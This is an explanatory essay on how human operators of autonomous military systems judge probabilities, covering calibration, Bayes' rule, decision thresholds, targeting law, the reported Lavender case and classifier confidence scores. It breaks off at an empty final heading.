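# Probability Judgment by Human Operators Overseeing Autonomous Military Systems

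## What the operator judges, and how such judgments are scored

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, carries out a task such as finding or engaging a target without further human input. The operator is the person who approves, vetoes or monitors what the system does. Before a weapon fires, or while it is selecting targets, the operator must judge how likely it is that the object on the screen is a threat, and how much to trust the system that flagged it.

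Research on how well people judge probabilities predates the current generation of weapons, and the military funded some of it. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review written for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, lists "They are planning an attack" and "Our alarm system is foolproof" among the statements to which a person might attach a probability. Direct evidence on operators of fielded autonomous weapons is still scarce. Most of the available evidence comes from decision aids and simulations, and from students, cadets and intelligence analysts, so the relevance of a finding depends on how closely the people and task studied resemble those operators and their work.

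### Approving, vetoing and monitoring

Some operators approve each action, an arrangement often called "human in the loop". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun. Its motion detectors pick out targets automatically, but a soldier decides on each shot.

Other operators hold a veto ("human on the loop"). A ship's defensive gun may select and engage incoming missiles by itself, because a salvo can arrive faster than anyone can approve each shot. The operator stops an engagement that looks wrong.

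An operator may also monitor several systems at once, such as six patrol drones that search a stretch of coast and each raise an alert when they detect something. The operator then has to decide where to look as well as what to believe, including when a drone raises no alert.

If the operator cannot decide, the gun on the ship fires but the sentry gun does not.

A decision aid is a system that recommends an identification or an action and leaves the choice to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the 2012 US definition reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Some weapons have both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, so the same equipment can be a decision aid or an autonomous system depending on the mode in use. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need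 an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The distinction still matters when reading the research, because experiments in which people accept or reject a machine's recommendation resemble the work of approving each action. Their results are a weaker guide to how people veto actions, and weaker still for how they watch six drones.

American doctrine may be moving towards the roles on which there is less evidence. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans currently initiate them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

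### Three probabilities in one case

Suppose a warship's system labels a fast, low track "anti-ship missile". The operator had taken it for a strike aircraft before the label appeared. Having weighed the label against the radar picture, the operator now puts 50% on a missile, 30% on a strike aircraft and 20% on a civilian aeroplane. Three different answers follow:

- The target is hostile with a probability of 80%, since the missile and the strike aircraft both count as hostile.
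- The system's identification is right with a probability of 50%.
- The operator's own identification is right with a probability of 30%.

These three numbers are consistent with one another, and an operator could give any of them in answer to a question that doesn't specify which one is wanted, such as "How sure are you?"

When there are only two labels, hostile and harmless, the probabilities constrain one another. If the system and the operator both call the track hostile, all three probabilities must be equal. If the system calls it hostile and the operator calls it harmless, the probabilities that each is right must add up to 100%. An operator who is 80% sure of "harmless" and 60% sure that the system is correct has made an arithmetical mistake, whatever the track turns out to be.

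The probability that the system is right about a particular track depends on both the system's general record and the base rate, meaning how common hostile objects are among everything the operator meets. That probability is therefore not necessarily 95% for a system that identified 95% of objects correctly in trials, though the two figures are easy to confuse.

Researchers ask for these probabilities in different ways. In what Lichtenstein and colleagues call the full-range method, a person gives the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a statement fixed in advance, such as "this track is hostile", is true. An answer of 10% therefore expresses confidence that the statement is false. In the half-range method, the person first picks one of two answers and then gives the probability that the choice is correct. This should be at least 50%, because a lower figure would favor the other answer. The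 full-range method suits the question of whether the target is hostile, and the half-range method suits the question of whether the operator has identified it correctly.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the judgments prove true. For a well-calibrated operator, 70% of the tracks judged 70% likely to be hostile should be hostile. Calibration can be assessed only over many judgments. A single harmless track does not show that "70%" was wrong, but Lichtenstein and colleagues note that something is wrong if a person assigns 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true.

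Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the outcomes justify. Someone who says 80% is overconfident if they are right 70% of the time and underconfident if they are right 95% of the time.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. A person can have either discrimination or calibration without the other.

The Brier score combines both. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the track was hostile, 0 if it was not), averaged over all judgments. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

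Take an operator who calls ten tracks "90% hostile", of which six turn out to be hostile. Each hostile track contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each harmless one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, and the average is 0.33. Had the operator called every track 60%, the total would have been 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40, and the score 0.24. (Lichtenstein and colleagues write the score in a form that also counts the squared gap for "not hostile", which doubles every figure, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

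The difference between 0.33 and 0.24 is entirely a matter of calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a partition by Murphy that makes this visible:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the mix of cases. With a share *c* of hostile tracks, it is *c*(1 − *c*), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other two terms group the judgments by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that proved hostile, averaged over all judgments. For the operator who always said 90%, it is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's hostile share and the overall share, averaged the same way. It rewards discrimination, and is zero for anyone who gives all ten tracks the same number. This operator's score is therefore 0.24 + 0.09 − 0 = 0.33.

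Two more invented operators, facing the same ten tracks, show why neither quality is enough alone.

| Probabilities given to the ten tracks | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four hostile), 40% for five (two hostile) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 90% for the six hostile, 80% for the four harmless | 0.262 | 0.24 | 0.262 |

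The operator who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing which track to engage. The operator in the bottom row separates hostile from harmless aircraft perfectly but scores worse, because 80% is far too high a probability to give a harmless aircraft. I think the bottom-row operator's problem is easier to fix.

Anyone with the record could learn to read this operator's "80%" as "harmless". Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a formal version of this remedy, proposed by Shuford and Brown, which fits a straight line to the points of a person's calibration curve and uses it to correct that person's answers for systematic bias. No such correction can extract information from an operator who gives every track the same number.

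### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the same record. In the method Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, an analyst collects many probability judgments whose outcomes are known, sorts them into bands (all answers from 60% to 69%, for example), and works out the share in each band that proved true. The analyst then plots that share on the vertical axis against the band's average stated probability on the horizontal axis. A perfectly calibrated person's points fall on the diagonal.

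The ten tracks at 90% give a single point, at 90% on the horizontal axis and 60% on the vertical, well below the diagonal. On a half-range curve, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. On a full-range curve, overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal. The curve is too low on the right, where, for example, 60% of the tracks rated 90% likely to be hostile are hostile, and too high on the left, where 30% of the tracks rated 10% likely to be hostile are. A full-range curve that lies below the diagonal along its whole length means that the operator overstates the threat at every level of probability.

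The curve also shows whether an operator's probabilities were too high or too low, which the calibration error does not show because squaring removes the sign. An operator who said 30% about tracks of which 60% were hostile would have the same calibration error, 0.09, as the one who said 90%.

Calibration curves based on few judgments can vary widely by chance. If an operator's "90%" were exactly right and the tracks were independent, six or fewer hostile tracks out of ten would occur only about 1% of the time, so the example is fair evidence of overconfidence. Eight or fewer would occur about 26% of the time, so a result of eight would be very weak evidence. Tracks that arrive in one formation are not independent, which weakens the evidence. Researchers often pool many people's answers to get enough data, but Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that pooling can hide individual differences and,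 when there are few questions, distort the result.

### Why calibrated trust is a different measure

In many military studies, people state no probabilities that could be scored. The studies record whether people followed the machine's advice, and they concern calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. Calibrated trust is easily confused with calibrated probability judgment.

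In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), two of whom were serving US officers, use "miscalibration" to mean relying on technology too much or too little. They argue that people struggle to set the right level of trust and often trust technology too much. Their evidence is mostly civilian and includes drivers who stop watching the road once Tesla's Autopilot is on, and the misplaced confidence in flight-control software that preceded two Boeing 737 Max crashes. These cases show what people did or failed to check, but they don't reveal what probabilities people had in mind.

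An operator's behaviour is a poor guide to that probability. For example, a decision aid might label 100 tracks hostile and be right about 80 of them. Two operators accept every label, but one privately puts 80% on each and the other 99%. Their logs would be identical, but their Brier scores would be 0.16 and about 0.20. A third, more cautious operator also puts 80% on each label but refuses to fire, judging a one-in-five chance of hitting something harmless too high. That log would look like distrust of a fairly reliable machine, although the operator's probabilities are calibrated. The cautious operator has a higher decision threshold than the first operator, meaning the probability above which they judge acting better than not acting.

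The rate of agreement can mislead even as a measure of trust. An operator who rejected 20 of the 100 labels at random would match the machine's error rate exactly, but would on average reject 16 correct labels and accept 16 wrong ones. To measure calibration, researchers have to ask operators for a probability before the outcome is known.

### What US policy asks of human judgment

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version that took effect on 25 January 2023 requires that such weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators and give transparent feedback on the system's status. Those who use the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules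 of engagement.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no standard of accuracy. An operator who identifies 95% of targets correctly and one who identifies 60% could both satisfy it. The directive's policy section sets no error rate for operators and does not require them to state a probability. The directive does provide for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but these apply to the autonomy's performance. The operator's role also helps determine whether a weapon needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review that most other autonomous weapons must pass, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vessels against materiel targets (objects rather than people). The policy section does not tie this exemption to the operator's accuracy.

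A US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh). This rules out rubber-stamping, but an operator who thinks hard about every target can still be badly calibrated. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision of the US directive on autonomous weapons for missing an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

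A further revision is due and may already exist. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline was 3 September. By early October there was no reliable public report of a new text, so the 2023 version is the latest one publicly available. The memorandum mentions respect for the chain of command and operational authorities but includes no instruction to measure how accurate operators' judgments are.

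## From an alert to a probability, and from a probability to a decision

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts radar tracks into hostile and harmless, flags 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of harmless ones. It has just flagged the track in front of the operator. The operator needs both figures and the base rate to find the probability that this track is hostile, which neither figure gives by itself.

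### Bayes' rule and the base rate

In a quiet sector, 10 of every 1,000 tracks are hostile. The classifier flags on average 9.5 of those 10, along with 2% of the 990 harmless tracks, which is 19.8. About 32% of the flagged tracks (9.5 of 29.3) are therefore hostile. In a busy sector with 200 hostile tracks per 1,000, the same classifier flags 190 hostile tracks and 16 harmless ones, so about 92% of the flagged tracks are hostile.

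Bayes' rule gives the general form of this calculation. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. With H for "the track is hostile" and F for "the classifier flags it":

P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(F | H) + P(not H) × P(F | not H)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior probability, here the base rate, and P(H | F) is the posterior probability, which the operator needs. For the quiet sector, the posterior probability is 0.01 × 0.95 ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02), or 0.32.

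The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5 times as likely from a hostile track as from a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds of hostility by 47.5. The odds rise from 1:99 to 47.5:99 in the quiet sector, and from 1:4 to 47.5:4 in the busy sector.

| | Quiet sector | Busy sector |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Hostile tracks flagged | 9.5 | 190 |
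| Harmless tracks flagged | 19.8 | 16 |
| Chance that a flagged track is hostile | 32% | 92% |
| Chance that an unflagged track is hostile | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| Share of all tracks classified correctly | 98.0% | 97.4% |

The bottom row shows why an operator can't use a system's accuracy to judge how likely a flag is to be right. The classifier is slightly more accurate in the quiet sector, even though two out of three flags there are wrong. Nearly all the tracks in that sector are harmless, so accuracy there depends mostly on leaving harmless tracks unflagged. A program that never flagged anything would be even more accurate there, at 99%.

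The operator seldom knows the base rate and has to estimate it from recent traffic or intelligence warnings. Small errors matter when hostile tracks are rare. Raising the base rate from 1% to 2% raises the probability that a flagged track is hostile from 32% to 49%. More evidence can make up for a poor starting estimate, but only if each new report adds information. *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity Upon Posterior Probability Estimation* (Schum, Goldstein and Southard, 1965) points out that two people with different priors will come to agree as evidence accumulates, provided that they are open-minded.

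### When several reports share one source

Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the track in the quiet sector, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The odds of hostility rise by another factor of 47.5, and the probability goes from 32% to 96%.

If the second report comes from a headquarters that is only relaying the first flag, it should leave the probability at 32%, because once the first flag was raised, the relay would have arrived whether the track was hostile or harmless. An operator who mistakes the relay for independent confirmation will raise the estimate to 96%. Making the same mistake with a third report of the flag will raise it to 99.9%.

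Many real cases lie between these two. For example, two radars of different makes can both misread an airliner flying an odd course. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms and flags 95% of hostile tracks, its agreement multiplies the odds that the track is hostile by only 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. The probability is then 48%.

An operator can't make this correction without knowing where each report came from. A Washington Post investigation of Israeli military intelligence, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes reports to senior commanders that did not show whether a finding came from a human analyst or an algorithm. One former senior official doubted that the people preparing the reports knew. In such a report, an algorithm's score and an analyst's note based on the same phone records would look like two separate pieces of evidence.

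### An Air Force test of people against the formula

Schum and colleagues ran two experiments at Ohio State University, under a US Air Force contract, to see how closely people's threat estimates matched Bayes' rule. A computer simulated the territory of an invented enemy called Aggressor, whose forces gathered in groups and moved towards the borders. Four participants acted as intelligence officers. They queried simulated reconnaissance flights and described each group on 25 attributes, such as its number of medium tank battalions, giving probabilities where they were unsure. Four other participants, the threat evaluators, read these descriptions, and each divided 100% probability among eight strategies the enemy might be following.

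The participants were paid volunteers, either upper-level undergraduates or graduate and professional students. All had taken part in at least one earlier experiment of the same kind.

The evaluators also estimated how likely each attribute was to take each of its possible values under each strategy. The computer applied a version of Bayes' rule to these estimates that allows for doubt about what the reconnaissance has shown. The comparison was therefore between each evaluator's direct judgment and a result calculated from that evaluator's own estimates. This makes the "Bayesian answer" a test of consistency, since the estimates behind it could be wrong.

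The simulation was easier than real warning work in two ways. It generated the attributes independently, so nobody could count one fact twice. The experimenters also told the evaluators, correctly, that all eight strategies were equally common, so the experiments cannot show whether people neglect base rates, the error that causes the damage in the quiet sector.

**Experience.** In the first experiment, evaluators judged six groups of forces in each of 30 four-hour sessions. At the start of a session, they learned the correct answers from the previous one and saw what the formula would have given. Until about session 15, the formula gave the correct strategy a higher probability than the evaluators did. After that, the probabilities were similar, and the difference over the whole experiment was not statistically significant.

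The formula did favour the right strategy more often than the evaluators did, in 387 of 716 judgments (54%) compared with their 335 (47%). Guessing would be right one time in eight. The difference between the formula and the evaluators was statistically significant, although one of the four evaluators did better than the formula.

The two results are consistent because the evaluators gave more extreme probabilities than their evidence justified, and the main score, which was the probability placed on the correct strategy, rewarded this. Someone who believes that strategy A has a 70% chance and B 30% can expect a score of 0.58 for saying so (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and 0.70 for putting 100% on A. The Brier score would penalise the exaggeration. Schum and colleagues recognised that the evaluators had nothing to lose by writing 1.0, and that it was less work than adjusting eight numbers. Some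 of the apparent overconfidence may therefore be a sensible response to the scoring.

The evaluators also varied widely in how much of the evidence they used. After session 28, two of them were still ignoring at least eight of the 25 attributes, while one of the better performers used as many as 23. The evaluators looked for the attributes that best separated the strategies, ruled out some strategies, and divided the probability among the rest. None followed the formula's step-by-step updating.

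The second experiment lowered the quality of the reconnaissance in three stages of ten sessions each. At the best level, an intelligence officer would read "2-1/2-ton cargo truck". At the middle level, the same truck appeared only as a "self-propelled vehicle", and at the worst level the vehicle counts were also off by up to about 10%. Three of the four evaluators had taken part in the first experiment.

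Schum and colleagues expected the formula's advantage to grow as the information got worse. The average probability that people assigned to the correct strategy fell from 62% to 54%, and the formula's fell from 56% to 52%. People's first choices were right 149 times out of 240 with the best information and 121 times with the worst, while the formula's were right 139 and 136 times. This pattern is in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant, and four evaluators are too few to settle the matter.

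Over all three levels, people put more probability on the correct strategy than the formula did (58% against 53%), but they picked it about as often (406 times against 400, out of 720). Schum and colleagues report that the difference in probability was significant, but their test treated 12 comparisons as independent although they came from only four people.

Earlier laboratory work had found the opposite error. In a task by the psychologist Ward Edwards, people saw poker chips drawn from one of two bags, one 70% red and the other 70% blue, and estimated how likely it was that the chips came from each bag. Their probabilities moved less than Bayes' rule required. Schum's evaluators, who had weeks of practice and regular feedback and faced no penalty for errors, moved theirs too far. I would not assume from either result that an operator's stated probability is generally too cautious or too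 bold.

### The decision threshold

Even a perfect probability does not settle whether to fire. That also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile. Call the cost of a false alarm, here a wrongful engagement, *F*, and the cost of a miss, which is letting a hostile track go, *M*. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Engaging is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Holding fire is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Engaging is the better choice when

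*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. For a ship whose crew would probably die if a missile got through, a miss might be four times as bad as a wrongful engagement, and the threshold would be 20%. At a 90% threshold, the operator should hold fire on a flag in the quiet sector but may engage on the same flag in the busy one.

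Calibration matters most near the threshold. The operator in the previous section called ten tracks "90% hostile" when six were hostile. If a wrongful engagement is about nine times as bad as a miss, and the threshold is therefore slightly below 90%, this operator engages all ten tracks. The four wrongful engagements are as bad as about 36 misses, whereas holding fire on all ten would have resulted in six misses.

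The formula leaves out the option of waiting for another look, which is often the best one if time allows. It also treats all false alarms alike, although shooting down an airliner, an empty drone and a friendly jet (the error Patriot batteries made in 2003) are very different mistakes. Even a correct engagement may kill bystanders. If engaging does bystander harm *B* whether or not the target is hostile, the threshold becomes (*F* + *B*) ÷ (*F* + *M*). If *B* is at least as large as *M*, the threshold is 100% or more, and no amount of confidence in the identification can justify firing.

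### Doubt and "reasonable certainty" in law

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and it has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. It also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it accepts as customary law the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets and the rule against excessive civilian harm.

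The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, argues that the law requires a reasonable, good-faith assessment based on what combatants know or reasonably should know at the time. The base rate seems to me a good candidate for something a commander should know. The paper rejects a standard of absolute certainty, under which the threshold would be 100% and almost nobody could lawfully fire.

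US rules of engagement in Iraq in 2003 used similar language. They required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. The rules attached no number to "reasonable certainty", so one operator could take it to mean 70% and another 95%, and both could believe they were following the rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law should set a minimum probability for identifying a target. A fixed minimum would give investigators a standard to check decisions against and would stop commanders from quietly accepting weaker identifications when the pace of operations rises. Engineers would also know what a system has to achieve.

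The threshold formula suggests an objection to one universal threshold, which would imply the same ratio between the harms of the two possible errors in every attack, whether the target was a missile seconds from a ship or a man asleep at home. Trumbull's approach is closer to this objection, because it makes legality depend on the weapon's capabilities and on how and where the operator uses it. A number would also be easy to satisfy on paper, since an operator could type "95%" without any record showing that their 95% judgments are right about 95% of the time. I find the objection to one universal threshold persuasive, but it is much weaker against requiring commanders to state and record a threshold for a particular operation.

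Trumbull's example shows how much the setting matters. An imaginary loitering munition recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for one. If it meets 5 armoured vehicles and 50 buses, about half of the objects it picks out will be buses. Trumbull proposes keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses generally park at night. If that leaves only two buses within its reach, about 96% of what it picks out will be armoured vehicles, even though the classifier is no better. He also proposes flying it at night, when a bus is unlikely to have children in it. This lowers *F* by making a mistake less terrible, though no less likely.

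### Lavender and the accepted level of error

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case in which commanders reportedly accepted a particular level of error. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. He reported that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant (Fortune, 2024). According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the system made errors in about 10% of cases, and staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure that it was male. According to Common Dreams, officers accepted this level of error. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) later reported that Israel routinely ran its AI systems at confidence levels as low as 80%.

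If such figures were well-calibrated probabilities, which a machine's score need not be, then under the threshold formula, accepting 90% would mean treating killing the wrong person as at most nine times as bad as letting a militant go. At 80%, the ratio would be at most four. These ratios leave out bystanders, and the bystander toll was reportedly high. The Post investigation cites Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that gathers soldiers' testimony, as saying that about 15 civilian deaths were considered acceptable for one low-level Hamas member.

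An average accuracy of 90% is also a weaker standard than a 90% threshold for each person. If 800 people on a list of 1,000 each have a 97.5% probability of being militants, and the other 200 each have a 60% probability, the list's average accuracy is 90%, but a commander with a 90% threshold should strike none of those 200.

The effect of a 10% error rate also depends on whether it is a share of the people marked or of the civilians scored. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) recounts that the sources behind the press reports said the system had marked 37,000 men as potential targets. If one in ten was marked in error, that makes 3,700 people. If instead a system wrongly marked 10% of all the civilians it scored, the result would be far worse. Among a million people, 30,000 of them militants, it would mark 97,000 civilians. Even if it also caught 90% of the militants, only 22% of the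 people marked would be militants.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the reports. The Washington Times (2024) quotes their statement that they use no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that analysts must verify targets independently. Elliott quotes another part of the statement, in which the IDF called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan likewise describe such tools as a preliminary step before review by lawyers and senior intelligence officers. Human Rights Watch (2024), however, concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

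Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both sides may be right, with the IDF describing what the tools were for and the anonymous sources describing how people used them once the war began. He points to the pace of the first 100 hours, when the air force struck 3,600 targets, or 36 an hour, with perhaps ten lawyers on duty at a time. Each lawyer would still have had about 17 minutes per target, which suggests haste but doesn't confirm the 20-second reviews. A former US military lawyer, commenting on the article, objected that the article relied too readily on unnamed sources and that the law doesn't require a lawyer to review every target.

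In the Post's December 2024 investigation, three people familiar with the systems said that Lavender did score people on their likelihood of being militants, which is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or from Gospel, a related system, took from three minutes to five hours. But two people said that at the start of the war the IDF cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration.

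Bayes' rule can illustrate how much such a cut could lower the probability that a prediction is right. Suppose the prediction is 50% likely to be right, and each independent piece of human intelligence that supports it multiplies the odds by five. The probability is 96% with two pieces, 83% with one, and still 50% with none. Another person told the Post that at times the only check was confirming that the target was male. That could at most roughly double the odds, since about half of all civilians are male, and it would raise them less if nearly everyone on the list was already male.

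*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post investigation in saying that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The vetting times partly support the first claim, but the accounts of missing corroboration weigh against it. The investigation does not give an accepted confidence level. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully check the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

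## What a confidence score on the screen tells an operator

A confidence score is the number a machine attaches to its output, such as the "0.90" beside a box labelled "tank". If the score is a well-calibrated probability, the operator can compare it directly with a decision threshold. Often it isn't, partly because of how classifiers produce it.

### How a classifier arrives at 0.90

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks. Take one that knows three labels: tank, truck and bus.

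1. The network receives the image as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel.
2. Successive layers combine these numbers, using weights that training has fixed, and end with one raw score per label, say 4.0 for tank, 1.5 for truck and 0.5 for bus.
3. A function called softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, which gives 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6. It then divides each result by their total, which gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.
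4. The display shows the label with the highest value: "tank 0.90".

The three values add up to 1, as probabilities must, but no step checks them against how often the network is right. If training had doubled all the raw scores, the network would pick the same label for every image and be no more accurate, but this tank would score 0.99. Training tends to enlarge the raw scores because it favors a higher value for the correct label. Even a network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can improve its training result this way.

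The values also cover only the labels the network was trained on. Given a picture of a combine harvester, this network would still divide a total of 1.0 among tank, truck and bus.

Engineers can adjust the confidence scores after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to confidence scores. They choose the number that makes the scores best fit the outcomes on labelled images kept out of training. Dividing by 2, for example, could turn "tank 0.90" into "tank 0.68". The adjustment works only if those images resemble the ones the system processes later.

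### Expected calibration error

Engineers usually summarise the mismatch between scores and accuracy as the expected calibration error. They sort a system's labels into bands by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct labels in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more labels. Here is an invented record of 100 labels:

| Score band | Labels | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
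|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Like the calibration term of the Brier score, it does not show whether the scores were too high or too low, but it averages the sizes of the gaps instead of their squares.

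The average hides the larger gap in the top band, where an operator is most likely to act. It also leaves out any object that the system never labelled.

### When the conditions change

An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program was trained to find a single missile from an oblique angle, and its performance collapsed when it had to find several missiles from a near-vertical angle, according to remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson in HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program estimated its own success rate at 90%, when the true rate was nearer 25%. An operator who trusted the 90% estimate would have accepted labels that were wrong about three times out of four. These figures are best taken as approximate because they come from a general's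 remarks and not from a published test.

A change in the base rate alone can have a similar effect. A score of 0.9 that was right 90% of the time in the previous section's busy sector would be right only about 27% of the time in the quiet one.

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) explains why coalition operations are especially exposed to this problem. Forces arrive with classifiers trained on data from earlier operations. The surroundings and the enemy's behaviour then change, nobody has time to label enough new images for retraining, and the enemy may try to feed the sensors misleading data. Analysts may also have to use a partner country's software, whose weaknesses they have not had a chance to learn.

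Their invented example is a classifier that has learned to distinguish two types of enemy vehicle by their camouflage patterns. If the enemy paints one type in the other's usual pattern, the classifier may give the wrong label with a high score, because nothing in the image is unfamiliar. An analyst could catch the mistake if they could see that the classifier was relying on the paint and knew that the enemy used the same patterns on both types. If the enemy introduces a new pattern, the system should instead warn that the image is unlike those it learned from.

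The warning concerns epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, for example when a vehicle is so blurred that it could be either type. A score of 0.5 can reflect either kind of uncertainty. The operator may want a sharper picture of a blurred vehicle but should distrust any label on an unfamiliar one. Softmax can also give an unfamiliar image a high score, and in 2020 Tomsett and colleagues still considered reliable uncertainty estimation an unsolved problem.

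Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times in 2026 that autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensive operations "where targets are not camouflaged". That limitation is probably real, because a manufacturer has little reason to invent it.

### A non-military test with simulated and real images

*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) measured how the confidence scores of two vision models for search-and-rescue robots changed when the images switched from computer renderings of a disaster arena to photographs of a physical copy of it. The models identified terrain such as grass, gravel and wood, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well a military system would recognise targets.

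One model classified small square patches of each image. It labelled about 60% of the patches correctly on the simulated images and 58% on the photographs, with expected calibration errors of 0.385 and 0.403. Because it was overconfident throughout, these figures imply average scores of about 0.99 and 0.98, so its scores were already badly misleading before the conditions changed. The increase in calibration error may be due to chance. Patches from one photograph resemble each other, and an analysis that allowed for this put the plausible change between a fall of 0.022 and a rise of 0.059.

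The other model marked out areas within each image. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.448 on the simulated images to 0.035 on the photographs, but the share of pixels it labelled also fell, from 6.0% to 1.0%. The labels that the researchers could score were right 98.5% of the time, and the scoring left out the unlabelled parts of the scene. If a target-recognition aid behaved like this, its operator would see a few accurate boxes and could easily mistake the unmarked 99% of the picture for empty ground.

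The researchers also fitted corrections on the simulated images and applied them to the photographs. Temperature scaling cut the patch classifier's error on the photographs from 0.403 to 0.067, but raised the other model's error from 0.035 to 0.642. That model's scores had been far too high in simulation, so the correction lowered them sharply. On the photographs, its labels were right 98.5% of the time, but their average score after correction was roughly 0.34. A military unit would need labelled images from its own area of operations to know whether a correction had helped or hurt.

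### How people read "59 percent likely hostile"

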